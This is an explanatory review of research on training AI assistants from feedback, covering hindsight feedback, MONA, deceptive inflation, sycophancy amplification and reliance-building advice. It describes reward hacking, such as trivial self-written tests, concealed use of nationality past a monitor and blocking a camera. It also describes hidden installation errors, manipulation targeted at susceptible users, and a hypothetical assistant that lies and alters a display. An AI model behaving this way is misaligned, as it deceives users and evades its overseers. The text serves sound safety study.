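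The researchers also checked the simulated customer by having 30 people evaluate each of ten pairs of stores and comparing the majority's choice with the language model's. The choices matched on all ten pairs, and the model's purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. People had the same explicit requirement as the model, which leaves little room for disagreement, and customers who aren't sure what they want would be harder to imitate.

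### Options the customer never took

A customer who buys a product learns about that product but not about the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a failure of their own hindsight-trained assistant that illustrates this problem. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant said that only option A met the requirement. The customer bought it and found that the racks adjusted, but the purchase didn't reveal that option B also had them for $180 less.

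By the paper's measure, this purchase has a utility of 770/950, or 0.81, so the customer lost about a fifth of the possible value. The outcome doesn't reveal this loss, and the researchers acknowledge that partial hindsight may therefore encourage an assistant to hide or misstate prices. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper machine. A simulator can easily provide that information, but real customers seldom learn about everything they didn't buy.

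The gap is widest for people who buy nothing, because even their later rating rests on a prediction of how the purchase would have gone. Suppose four in five customers who follow a recommendation get a suitable television and give the assistant a 5, while the fifth gets an unsuitable one and gives the assistant a 1. The average is 4.2. If customers who are warned against buying feel well looked after and give the assistant a 4.5, training favours warning people against buying, even though most of them would have been happy with the television.

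Liang and colleagues' assistant reached a true utility of 0.43 with human customers. An assistant that talked every customer out of buying would score 0, so theirs did not simply learn to discourage everyone. But 0 is still better than the −0.16 of the assistant trained on immediate feedback, so discouraging everyone would also have looked like an improvement.

In a shop, developers could fix much of this by telling customers whether the item they turned down would have met their needs, since its specification already exists. No such record exists for the job a person didn't take or the treatment they refused. A simulator could estimate what would have happened, but the developers would have no real outcome to check the estimate against.

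### Harms that the rating misses

Even an accurate report on the chosen option covers a limited period. Within a month, a buyer can discover that a television lacks 8K, but not that its panel tends to fail after three years. The theorem's remedy is to show the evaluator more of the future. With real outcomes this means waiting, and if a rating takes three years, the developer will have long since replaced the system being rated.

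Advertisers often face this problem because a purchase may follow an advert by days or weeks. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendation, describes two common responses, which are to correct the training data for customers who have not bought anything yet but still might, and to predict the eventual outcome from early signals such as clicks. For an assistant that gives advice, relying on early signals would bring back much of the original weakness, since a misleading message can leave the user enthusiastic for the first week.

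Delayed successes can also be too rare to learn from. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes this problem in training that compares a small group of attempts and rewards only success. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, a group of four will contain no success about 81 percent of the time. All four attempts then get the same score, so there is no basis for reinforcing one over another.

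Some harms are never visible to the person who gives the rating. A television that records what its owner watches and sells the data may work perfectly in every way the owner can see. The rater may also never learn of harm to someone else, such as a neighbour kept awake by loudspeakers the assistant recommended. A simulated outcome could include these facts, but only if the developers thought to ask for them.

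Hindsight gives even less protection against changes in what people want. The preferences $\theta$ in Liang and colleagues' formulas have no time index, so the same preferences apply before and after the conversation. In the training experiments, the customer's prompt states the requirement, and the assistant cannot remove it. The human participants also had a fixed requirement, so none of these experiments can show what happens when an assistant changes the standard people use to judge it.

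With real customers, hindsight feedback resembles the final reward objective that Carroll and colleagues analysed, in which the person as they are at the end judges everything that came before. An assistant that persuades a customer to stop caring whether their problem is solved will get a sincere good rating a month later. A simulator could show the outcome to a copy of the customer from before the chat. That would remove the reward for this kind of persuasion, but it would also ignore anything worthwhile the customer had learned.

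When an agent takes many actions, rewarding later outcomes also gives it a reason to use early actions to influence what the evaluator will see. This is the main objection from researchers who prefer to collect approval before any outcome is known.

### Training on events that have already happened

Simulated outcomes are only as good as the simulator, but real outcomes can replace them when the task is forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on thousands of questions about news events whose results were already on record. The researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs and used its platform to generate the data.

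For each question, the model saw only news articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability $p$ that an event would happen. A second language model, which could read later articles, established whether it did. The second model stayed fixed throughout and never saw the forecasts, so there was no way for the forecaster to persuade it. With $y=1$ if the event happened and $y=0$ if it didn't, the reward was

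$$y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

This is a proper scoring rule, like the one for the counterfactual oracle. The forecaster made four attempts at each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the event happened and the four forecasts were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, their scores would be −1.61, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.11. The average is −0.73, so training would reinforce the reasoning behind the 0.9 most and discourage the reasoning behind the 0.2.

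The researchers trained the model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. They tested it on later questions, including 500 they had generated in the same way and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error, and calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both.

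| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

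Training reduced the Brier score on Metaculus questions by 27 percent and made the smaller model outperform the much larger one. However, the untrained model was barely better than answering 50 percent to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers also discarded questions that the second model couldn't settle with high confidence, which excluded events whose results are disputed or unclear.

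These results show that a language model can learn a lot from real outcomes without anyone rating its answers. Turtel and colleagues' procedure guarantees that the outcomes are independent of the model, because every event had been decided before the model made its forecast. Advice has no such guarantee, because people act on it and their actions produce the outcome that the developer later uses as feedback. A forecaster that affects events can gain from self-fulfilling predictions, and an adviser has the same opportunity whenever people follow its advice.

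A purchase also reveals less than a court ruling. Once a court has ruled, the developer can score every possible forecast of the ruling, which is how one result served to compare four attempts. When a customer has bought option B, the developer knows how option B turned out but can't score advice that would have led to option A. Archived purchases therefore can't train an adviser the way archived news can train a forecaster.

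A developer could combine the two methods by training a world model on resolved outcomes and using it to provide hindsight. This would give the world model the outside check that Liang and colleagues' version lacks. But records of past purchases show only how products suited the people who chose them. If customers with large living rooms bought most of the large televisions, a world model trained on those records may predict that anyone would enjoy one, including a customer in a small flat whom the assistant has persuaded to buy one. To learn what happens when advice changes a decision, the developer would need records in which the advice varied at random. Turtel and colleagues trained only on events that were already over. They have not yet tested the method in live use, where later training data could include events that the model's own forecasts had influenced.

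## Approval before outcomes: MONA and its dispute with hindsight feedback

Hindsight feedback gives a system time to influence what its evaluator sees before judging an action. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) remove that opportunity by having the evaluator judge earlier. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the evaluator forecasts how useful each action will be, and training never uses the action's later outcomes. The researchers designed the method for future systems whose plans people may not understand well enough to judge.

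### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues define single-step reward hacking as getting a high reward for one undesired action. For example, a shopping assistant falsely promises 8K resolution and gets five stars at the end of the chat. In multi-step reward hacking, a system gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. For example, an assistant asks for access to a customer's email in March, then uses it in April to delete a recall notice for the customer's television before the customer rates the television.

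The researchers expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to catch. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. Long plans can also lead to situations nobody has seen. Their example of an opaque plan is a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Go has an exact score, so a baffling plan that wins is a good plan. But when the score is flawed, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling plan with a high score is a discovery or a hack.

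One response is scalable oversight, which gives people tools or assistance to judge work they couldn't judge unaided. MONA instead tries to limit the system to plans whose value people can already see.

### The objective and the theorem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. In state $s_i$, the policy $\pi$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

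$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(s_i,a)+\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. MONA drops the sum and puts a forecast in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big].$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ comes from the environment. The approval $r^A$ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The evaluator can work hard on this estimate and ask the system to explain why the action is a good idea, but must not base it on what the action actually led to. To adapt an existing training program, developers only need to cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run the usual update.

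Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action the system takes. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has a control incentive over the state the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the current approval, but not over later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all the later states and rewards. The proof uses the path test for a single decision. Later rewards are not part of what a MONA agent maximizes at that step, so no path runs from the action through a later state to the agent's score.

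The theorem does not rule out an agent gaining within a single step by making a human rater expect good results, and the researchers say that MONA can't solve sycophancy in individual replies. The theorem also covers only the incentives in the training update. Developers who picked the best of several finished agents by total reward would make later rewards count again, much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

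Short-sighted training can still produce a capable agent. If the approval equals the reward an expert would collect after the action, the agent collects at least as much in total as the expert. At each step, it picks the best action assuming the expert will take over afterwards, and repeating this can't make its total worse than the expert's. If the approval perfectly forecast the highest possible future reward, the agent would be optimal. But if the reward is flawed, the highest reward may come from hacking, and training on a perfect forecast of it would teach the agent to hack. MONA's protection therefore depends on the evaluator forecasting what they consider useful.

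### Writing tests and then code

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the coding experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to solve it. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer so that it had something to learn. They think this instruction affected training in subtle ways.

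After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The program passed every test but couldn't sort anything. Later in training, the agent settled on ten copies of one test and a program that always gave the same answer. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents received less training reward but wrote better programs, as measured by tests the agents hadn't written.

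Under ordinary training, the trivial tests got credit for the program's high score. MONA removed that credit, but it also gave the agent no reason to write demanding tests, since the rater ignored coverage. So the MONA agents probably wrote varied tests because the model already tended to. A model that started out writing trivial tests might have continued.

A single-step hack also remained possible, in which the program checks which test is running and returns the expected answer. Such programs are long, so the length penalty discouraged them here.

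### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the second experiment, the same model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on that summary. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70 percent of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

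Agents with ordinary training scored well above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, so nationality must have been affecting their decisions. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the change made no difference to their performance. They had earned no reward for including information in their summaries that would help the later decision.

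The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so mentioning nationality would have increased the agent's reward. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

They also tested whether the hack needed two coordinated steps by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen model (one that was no longer learning). Early in ordinary training, the frozen model used the summaries nearly as well as the agent did, so the hack required little coordination. By the end, the agent used them much better than the frozen model did, because its two steps had adapted to each other.

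A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The agents could have profited by taking turns to win at very low prices. With ordinary training they tried this but never did so consistently, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### Camera Dropbox

Longer plans were impractical to study with language models, so the researchers used a small grid world based on a toy problem by Stuart Armstrong. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent's reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for each step. For example, it gets 0.94 for pushing in one box in 6 steps, but 1.80 if it first blocks the camera with one box and then gets both into the hole in 20 steps.

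In this setting, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimise. At one step, which is MONA, the agent learned the intended behaviour. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors it still performed well without hacking at some horizons. Without any approval, a short-sighted agent often failed at the task, although it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

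MONA also removed an existing hack. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one trained from scratch. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

However, the approval in these tests came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. The tests therefore show how MONA performs when the evaluator knows the right plan and makes random mistakes. People's mistakes are often systematic, and an agent can learn to exploit a mistake that an evaluator makes every time.

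### When a frozen model finishes the task

Forecasting an action's results is hard, so a developer might prefer to have another model complete the task and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. The agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, and the agent no longer had a reason to coordinate with its future self.

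The reward hacking returned as the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without detecting this. Changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decision. This had not happened when approval came from a model that only rated the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen-model design as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The result points to a risk in scoring decoupled queries with rollouts, where a model continues from the action to see how it ends. Suppose the system carries out one action, and the evaluator scores a separately drawn query by letting a frozen model continue from it. The separate draw still cancels any uniform shift in scores caused by the action taken. But the score now depends on how the query affects the frozen model, so training reinforces queries that steer that model towards high scores. Drawing the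 query independently doesn't prevent this, because the influence comes from the query itself.

The rollout caused harm only because its final reward was wrong. If the loan reward had favoured fair decisions, a summary that steered the frozen model towards a high reward would have been a better summary. Rollouts are therefore much safer when developers can measure the result accurately, but developers also need MONA least in those cases.

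The researchers list ways to form approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table gives a weakness of each.

| How the evaluator forms the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects good steps in plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | May be mistaken or persuaded |
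| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The action may steer them into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Training rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality and uses the result | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

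The researchers expect the second method to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than making and carrying out one's own. They used this kind of approval in their main language-model experiments. They left it to later work to measure how safety differs between the methods in a realistic setting.

### A learned evaluator

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, began to address that question in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first examined the data that the Google DeepMind team had released from its own training runs. At the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. These figures quantify the original contrast, but they don't independently replicate it because they come from the same runs.

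The new experiments replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

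That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to carry out a plan that involves blocking a camera first. Heath acknowledges this and says longer training could produce either a competent agent or renewed hacking. The absence of hacking in this run is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

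The design also departs from MONA's main purpose. Farquhar and colleagues want protection that works when the evaluator can't recognise hacking, but a classifier that predicts hacking needs labelled examples of it. A stricter test would give the evaluator no such examples and match the training length of the original runs.

### Whether the evaluator should see the outcome

The MONA researchers recommend that evaluators judge an action before seeing its outcome, while Liang and colleagues recommend judging it afterward. Liang and colleagues argue that a system can inflate the evaluator's forecast of the outcome, so RLHS shows the evaluator a simulated outcome first.

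Farquhar and colleagues reply that this addresses sycophancy, which they class as single-step reward hacking, but that showing evaluators the outcomes rewards multi-step hacking. They cite their frozen-model experiment as an example of hindsight feedback failing. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it is safer to collect evaluators' forecasts instead and to deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight. Liang and colleagues don't discuss MONA.

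The television shop example shows how both can be right. As before, the listing leaves out the resolution, and the customer needs 8K and values a suitable set at 1. This time, the assistant also installs the television and can change a setting so that the screen displays "8K" whatever the panel's true resolution. The customer judges by that display.

| What the assistant does | Customer's forecast when it acts | Customer's judgment after a month | True average value |
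|---|---|---|---|
| Says the resolution isn't listed, so the customer buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says the set has 8K | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Says the set has 8K, then changes the display | 0.9 for the claim, 0 for the change | 1 | −0.4 |

If the assistant can only talk, Liang and colleagues are right to prefer hindsight feedback. Approval given when the assistant makes the claim reinforces the lie, and so would MONA if the customer supplied the approval. A judgment made a month later penalises the lie.

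Once the assistant can also change the display, the later rating reinforces the lie and the change together. This is a multi-step hack, because the lie alone leads to a bad rating and the change has no benefit without a sale. Although MONA still reinforces the original lie, it gives the assistant no credit for the later rating, and the customer has no reason to approve of the change when the assistant makes it.

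To fix that with MONA, the shop would need an evaluator who can check the claim, such as an employee with the manufacturer's specification. Farquhar and colleagues have this kind of help in mind when they recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight. It would be easy to provide here, but much harder for advice that can't be checked against a specification.

Simulation partly answers the objection to hindsight feedback. Developers can hide a conversation from the simulator, but if the assistant installed something, the simulator has to know, because the outcome depends on it. Farquhar and colleagues grant that a simulator protects against tricks it can't represent. For example, training can't reward changing a display setting if the simulator doesn't have one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple request to a simulator may not capture multi-stage processes, which will need more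 adaptive simulations.

The frozen-model experiment is only partly analogous to RLHS. In RLHS, a simulated customer acts on the assistant's advice, much as the frozen model acted on the summary, so the assistant can gain by steering the customer. But the loan reward was deliberately wrong, while the shopping outcome correctly reflected whether a product met the customer's requirement. The shop wants the assistant to steer customers towards products that meet their requirements.

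Each group tested mainly the problem its own method addresses. The assistants in the RLHS study could influence customers only by what they said, and could not alter the evidence of what happened afterwards. The MONA experiments used models or computed values as evaluators, so they provide little evidence about persuading a person. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on a task that allows both kinds of influence. For advice in a short conversation with an outcome that is easy to check, the evidence for hindsight feedback is stronger than the evidence for MONA because it includes results from human customers. For agents that take many actions in the same environment where their evaluator gathers evidence, the MONA researchers' objection is serious, and the shopping results do not address it.

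### What MONA costs and whether anyone uses it

MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because only ordinary training maximizes that reward. This was an advantage in the coding experiment, where the measured reward was misleading, but it is a loss when the reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's surprising move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human evaluators wouldn't have approved of it in advance.

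A developer can recover some performance by letting training count rewards over the next few steps and using approval only for what comes after. In Camera Dropbox, this tended to improve performance but made hacking more likely. The agent could look further ahead without learning to block the camera when blocking it took more boxes, but in practice developers wouldn't know how many steps the simplest hack needs. Looking further ahead also doesn't always improve performance. The researchers construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

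Step size matters for the same reason. As with decoupled approval, a large enough step can contain an entire hack, while very small steps require many more forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately, and well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm.

In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. Those systems were too weak, and their work too inconsequential, to justify the loss of performance, and developers could still expect to notice and correct reward hacking. The researchers recommended more monitoring first, except where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures of some safety property and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour the monitor misses survives.

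That advice applied to much less capable models than those of late 2026, and the researchers tied it to the capabilities of the time. Even so, no laboratory appears to have announced that it trained a released model with MONA. Ordinary chatbot training is already close to myopic when people rate one reply at a time. But a laboratory would have to give up measured performance to use MONA instead of training an agent on the final result of a long task, which isn't myopic.

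## Influence that remains when the feedback rule works as intended

A laboratory could run MONA or any of the other designs exactly as described and still train a system that influences people badly. The designs control when the evaluator gives a judgment, which action the judgment covers and how it enters the training update. They can't ensure that the evaluator saw what happened or judged it fairly. They also barely address how months of advice affect one person, or what the model learns to aim for.

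### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed training in which the system knows the full state of the world and the evaluator sees only traces of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened in each attempt, estimates how good the attempt was, and compares the estimates. Standard training treats these comparisons as accurate, so it maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, how good the system's work looks on average, instead of $J$, how good it is.

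The gap between the two has two parts. Write $\bar E^+$ for the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, counting zero where they don't, and $\bar E^-$ for the average amount by which they underestimate it. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not actually the best one. Compared with the best policy, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system increases overestimation to look better, and overjustification when it does worse work to avoid being underrated. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the state of the world fully determines what the evaluator sees.

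In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics processors. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the command discards errors. If it fails and the errors are discarded, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the assistant had skipped it.

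Suppose that installing CUDA works half the time. A working installation is worth 10, skipping CUDA is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worse, at −8, because the user doesn't know to repair it. An evaluator who finds no mention of CUDA in the log thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure, and so values the log at −2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
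|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −2 |
| Installs it normally | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs it and discards errors | 1 | 4 |

Training favours discarding the errors, an example of deceptive inflation. An evaluator would rate installing normally highest only if their suspicion was above 62.5 percent. Lang and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in their version of the example, and their simulated training runs switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

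Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help, however. In the second example, a successful installation of the software package NumPy leaves nothing in the log by default. A suspicious evaluator assumes that the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read, a behavior called overjustification.

The researchers also tried giving the learning algorithm the evaluator's beliefs, so that it could allow for what the evaluator couldn't see. In four simulated cases where standard training failed, the algorithm then found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. This approach can fail because feedback may fit several objectives equally well. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator with or without discarded errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal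 only an average value for the two cases. Those choices are also consistent with an objective that rewards discarding errors. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to work out what each evaluator believes when they see each log.

Approval in advance can help here, because the evaluator judges the command itself and can see that it discards errors. This works only if someone reads and understands every command. Hindsight feedback helps if the outcome exposes the failure, such as when the user tries to run a program that needs CUDA. Decoupling does not help, because an evaluator who judges a separately drawn action by the log it would leave makes the same mistake about that action.

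Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world. This makes the evaluator's task easier than it is with many assistants, which write their own reports of what they did and so have another way to make a good impression.

### Raters who already favour agreement

An evaluator can have all the facts and still prefer the wrong answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which a user states or implies something false. They assume an idealized form of training that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes. Let $A$ be 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The agreement rate then changes by

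$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\pi_\beta$ the model after it. The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones.

If a model endorses a particular false belief 20 percent of the time, and the reward gives every agreeing response one point more than every correction, training raises the agreement rate to 40 percent at $\beta=1$ and to 65 percent at $\beta=2$. A model that never agreed before training would stay at zero, because this kind of training only reweights responses the model already gives.

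The extra point comes from the raters. For each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, their choices give the odds that they prefer the agreeing answer. A reward model that reproduces those choices exactly favours agreement on average when the average logarithm of these odds is above zero. A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee this. If raters chose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairings out of ten and 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average would be about −0.09 and the reward would slightly favour correction.

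Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards agreement either because the agreeing answer feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. In a chat app, the user who clicks thumbs-up is usually the person who wrote the prompt.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken view or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers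 grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction of change, but the 30 to 40 percent figure applies to these reward models and to prompts designed to encourage agreement, so the share may differ in real conversations.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses when the user's belief is false:

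$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the average over the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty yields the policy closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the original model. In the example above, $\lambda$ is 1 and the agreement rate returns to 20 percent. It doesn't fall further because the penalty is meant only to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

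The paper doesn't test the penalty in training. The penalty would need a detector that reliably recognises agreement, even when it is expressed softly through selective framing, and a model trained against the detector could learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a rougher version of the idea, subtracting an agreement score from the reward, reduced sycophancy.

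Most designs that block influence would preserve this bias. Decoupling works against actions that must be taken before they can raise their own scores, but an agreeing answer has its advantage from the start, so decoupling doesn't remove it. A counterfactual design asks what the person would have said without the system's influence, but that person would also like to hear that they are right. Hindsight feedback does better when the mistake has visible consequences. A customer who wrongly believes that every large television has 8K resolution will find out at home, but someone with a mistaken view of history may never experience a consequence that corrects it.

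### Users who are easy to influence

The covariance formula applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes any information the system has about the user. Idealized training can therefore increase harmful agreement with one kind of user, however rare, while reducing it with everyone else. This is consistent with a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues, in which a therapy chatbot learned to target the 2 percent of simulated users who would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour.

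In the main version of that experiment, the background descriptions of the susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model also targeted these users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other cues. An auditor would have trouble noticing this targeting. If a system misbehaves only with 2 percent of users, a random sample of 50 conversations will contain no misbehaviour about 36 percent of the time. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse than before training.

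Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, with limited success. One was to mix standard safety data into the training, up to 75 percent of the total. In the therapy setting the harmful behaviour hardly changed, but the models scored better on the public tests, which made the problem harder to find. The other was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter tended to miss.

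A partial remedy is to have paid raters score the model's answers instead of the user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the particular rater, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn whatever works on raters in general, and the developer loses the user's own knowledge of whether the advice helped.

These experiments used simulated users and small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation in longer ones, but training became too unstable to show any increase compared with conversations of one or two steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an assistant might influence someone who consults it every day for a year.

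### Advice that builds reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, approaches that longer relationship with a mathematical model. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the system's advice in round $t$. In each round the system either gives a plain, maximally helpful answer or sends a cultivating message, which is engaging or flattering, slightly less useful, and makes the person more reliant. After a cultivating message,

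$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly the message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. After a plain answer, the last term drops out.

The system's reward is the person's approval in each round. A cultivating message loses $c$ points of approval straight away. But approval also includes a bonus of $\alpha\varepsilon_t$, on the assumption that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher. If reliance never fades, one cultivating message raises the bonus in every later round by $\alpha\eta(1-\varepsilon)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, which is the weight the system gives to approval one round later, those gains add up to $\alpha\eta(1-\varepsilon)\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cultivation pays until that sum falls to $c$, which happens at

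$$\hat\varepsilon=1-\frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\eta\gamma}.$$

The table uses Oberman's values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 for both $c$ and $\eta$, with no fading, and starts from a person who ignores the advice completely.

| Discount factor | Level at which cultivation stops | Cultivating messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Never starts | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 44 |

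The best plan is to send all the cultivating messages first and give plain answers from then on. An inspector who arrived after round 44 would see only helpful replies to a person who follows nearly all of them. Checking the system before launch wouldn't help much either, since the person's reliance starts at zero and grows afterwards.

The figures depend on strong assumptions, and Oberman offers no experimental data for them. The person in the model either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. They never use the advice as information to form their own plan, as many people do with an adviser. The model also assumes that the person's wants stay fixed, that there is an approval bonus, and that the system plans perfectly. The pattern also changes if reliance fades. In one such case that Oberman computed, the system never stops cultivating the person's reliance, which settles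 at two-thirds.

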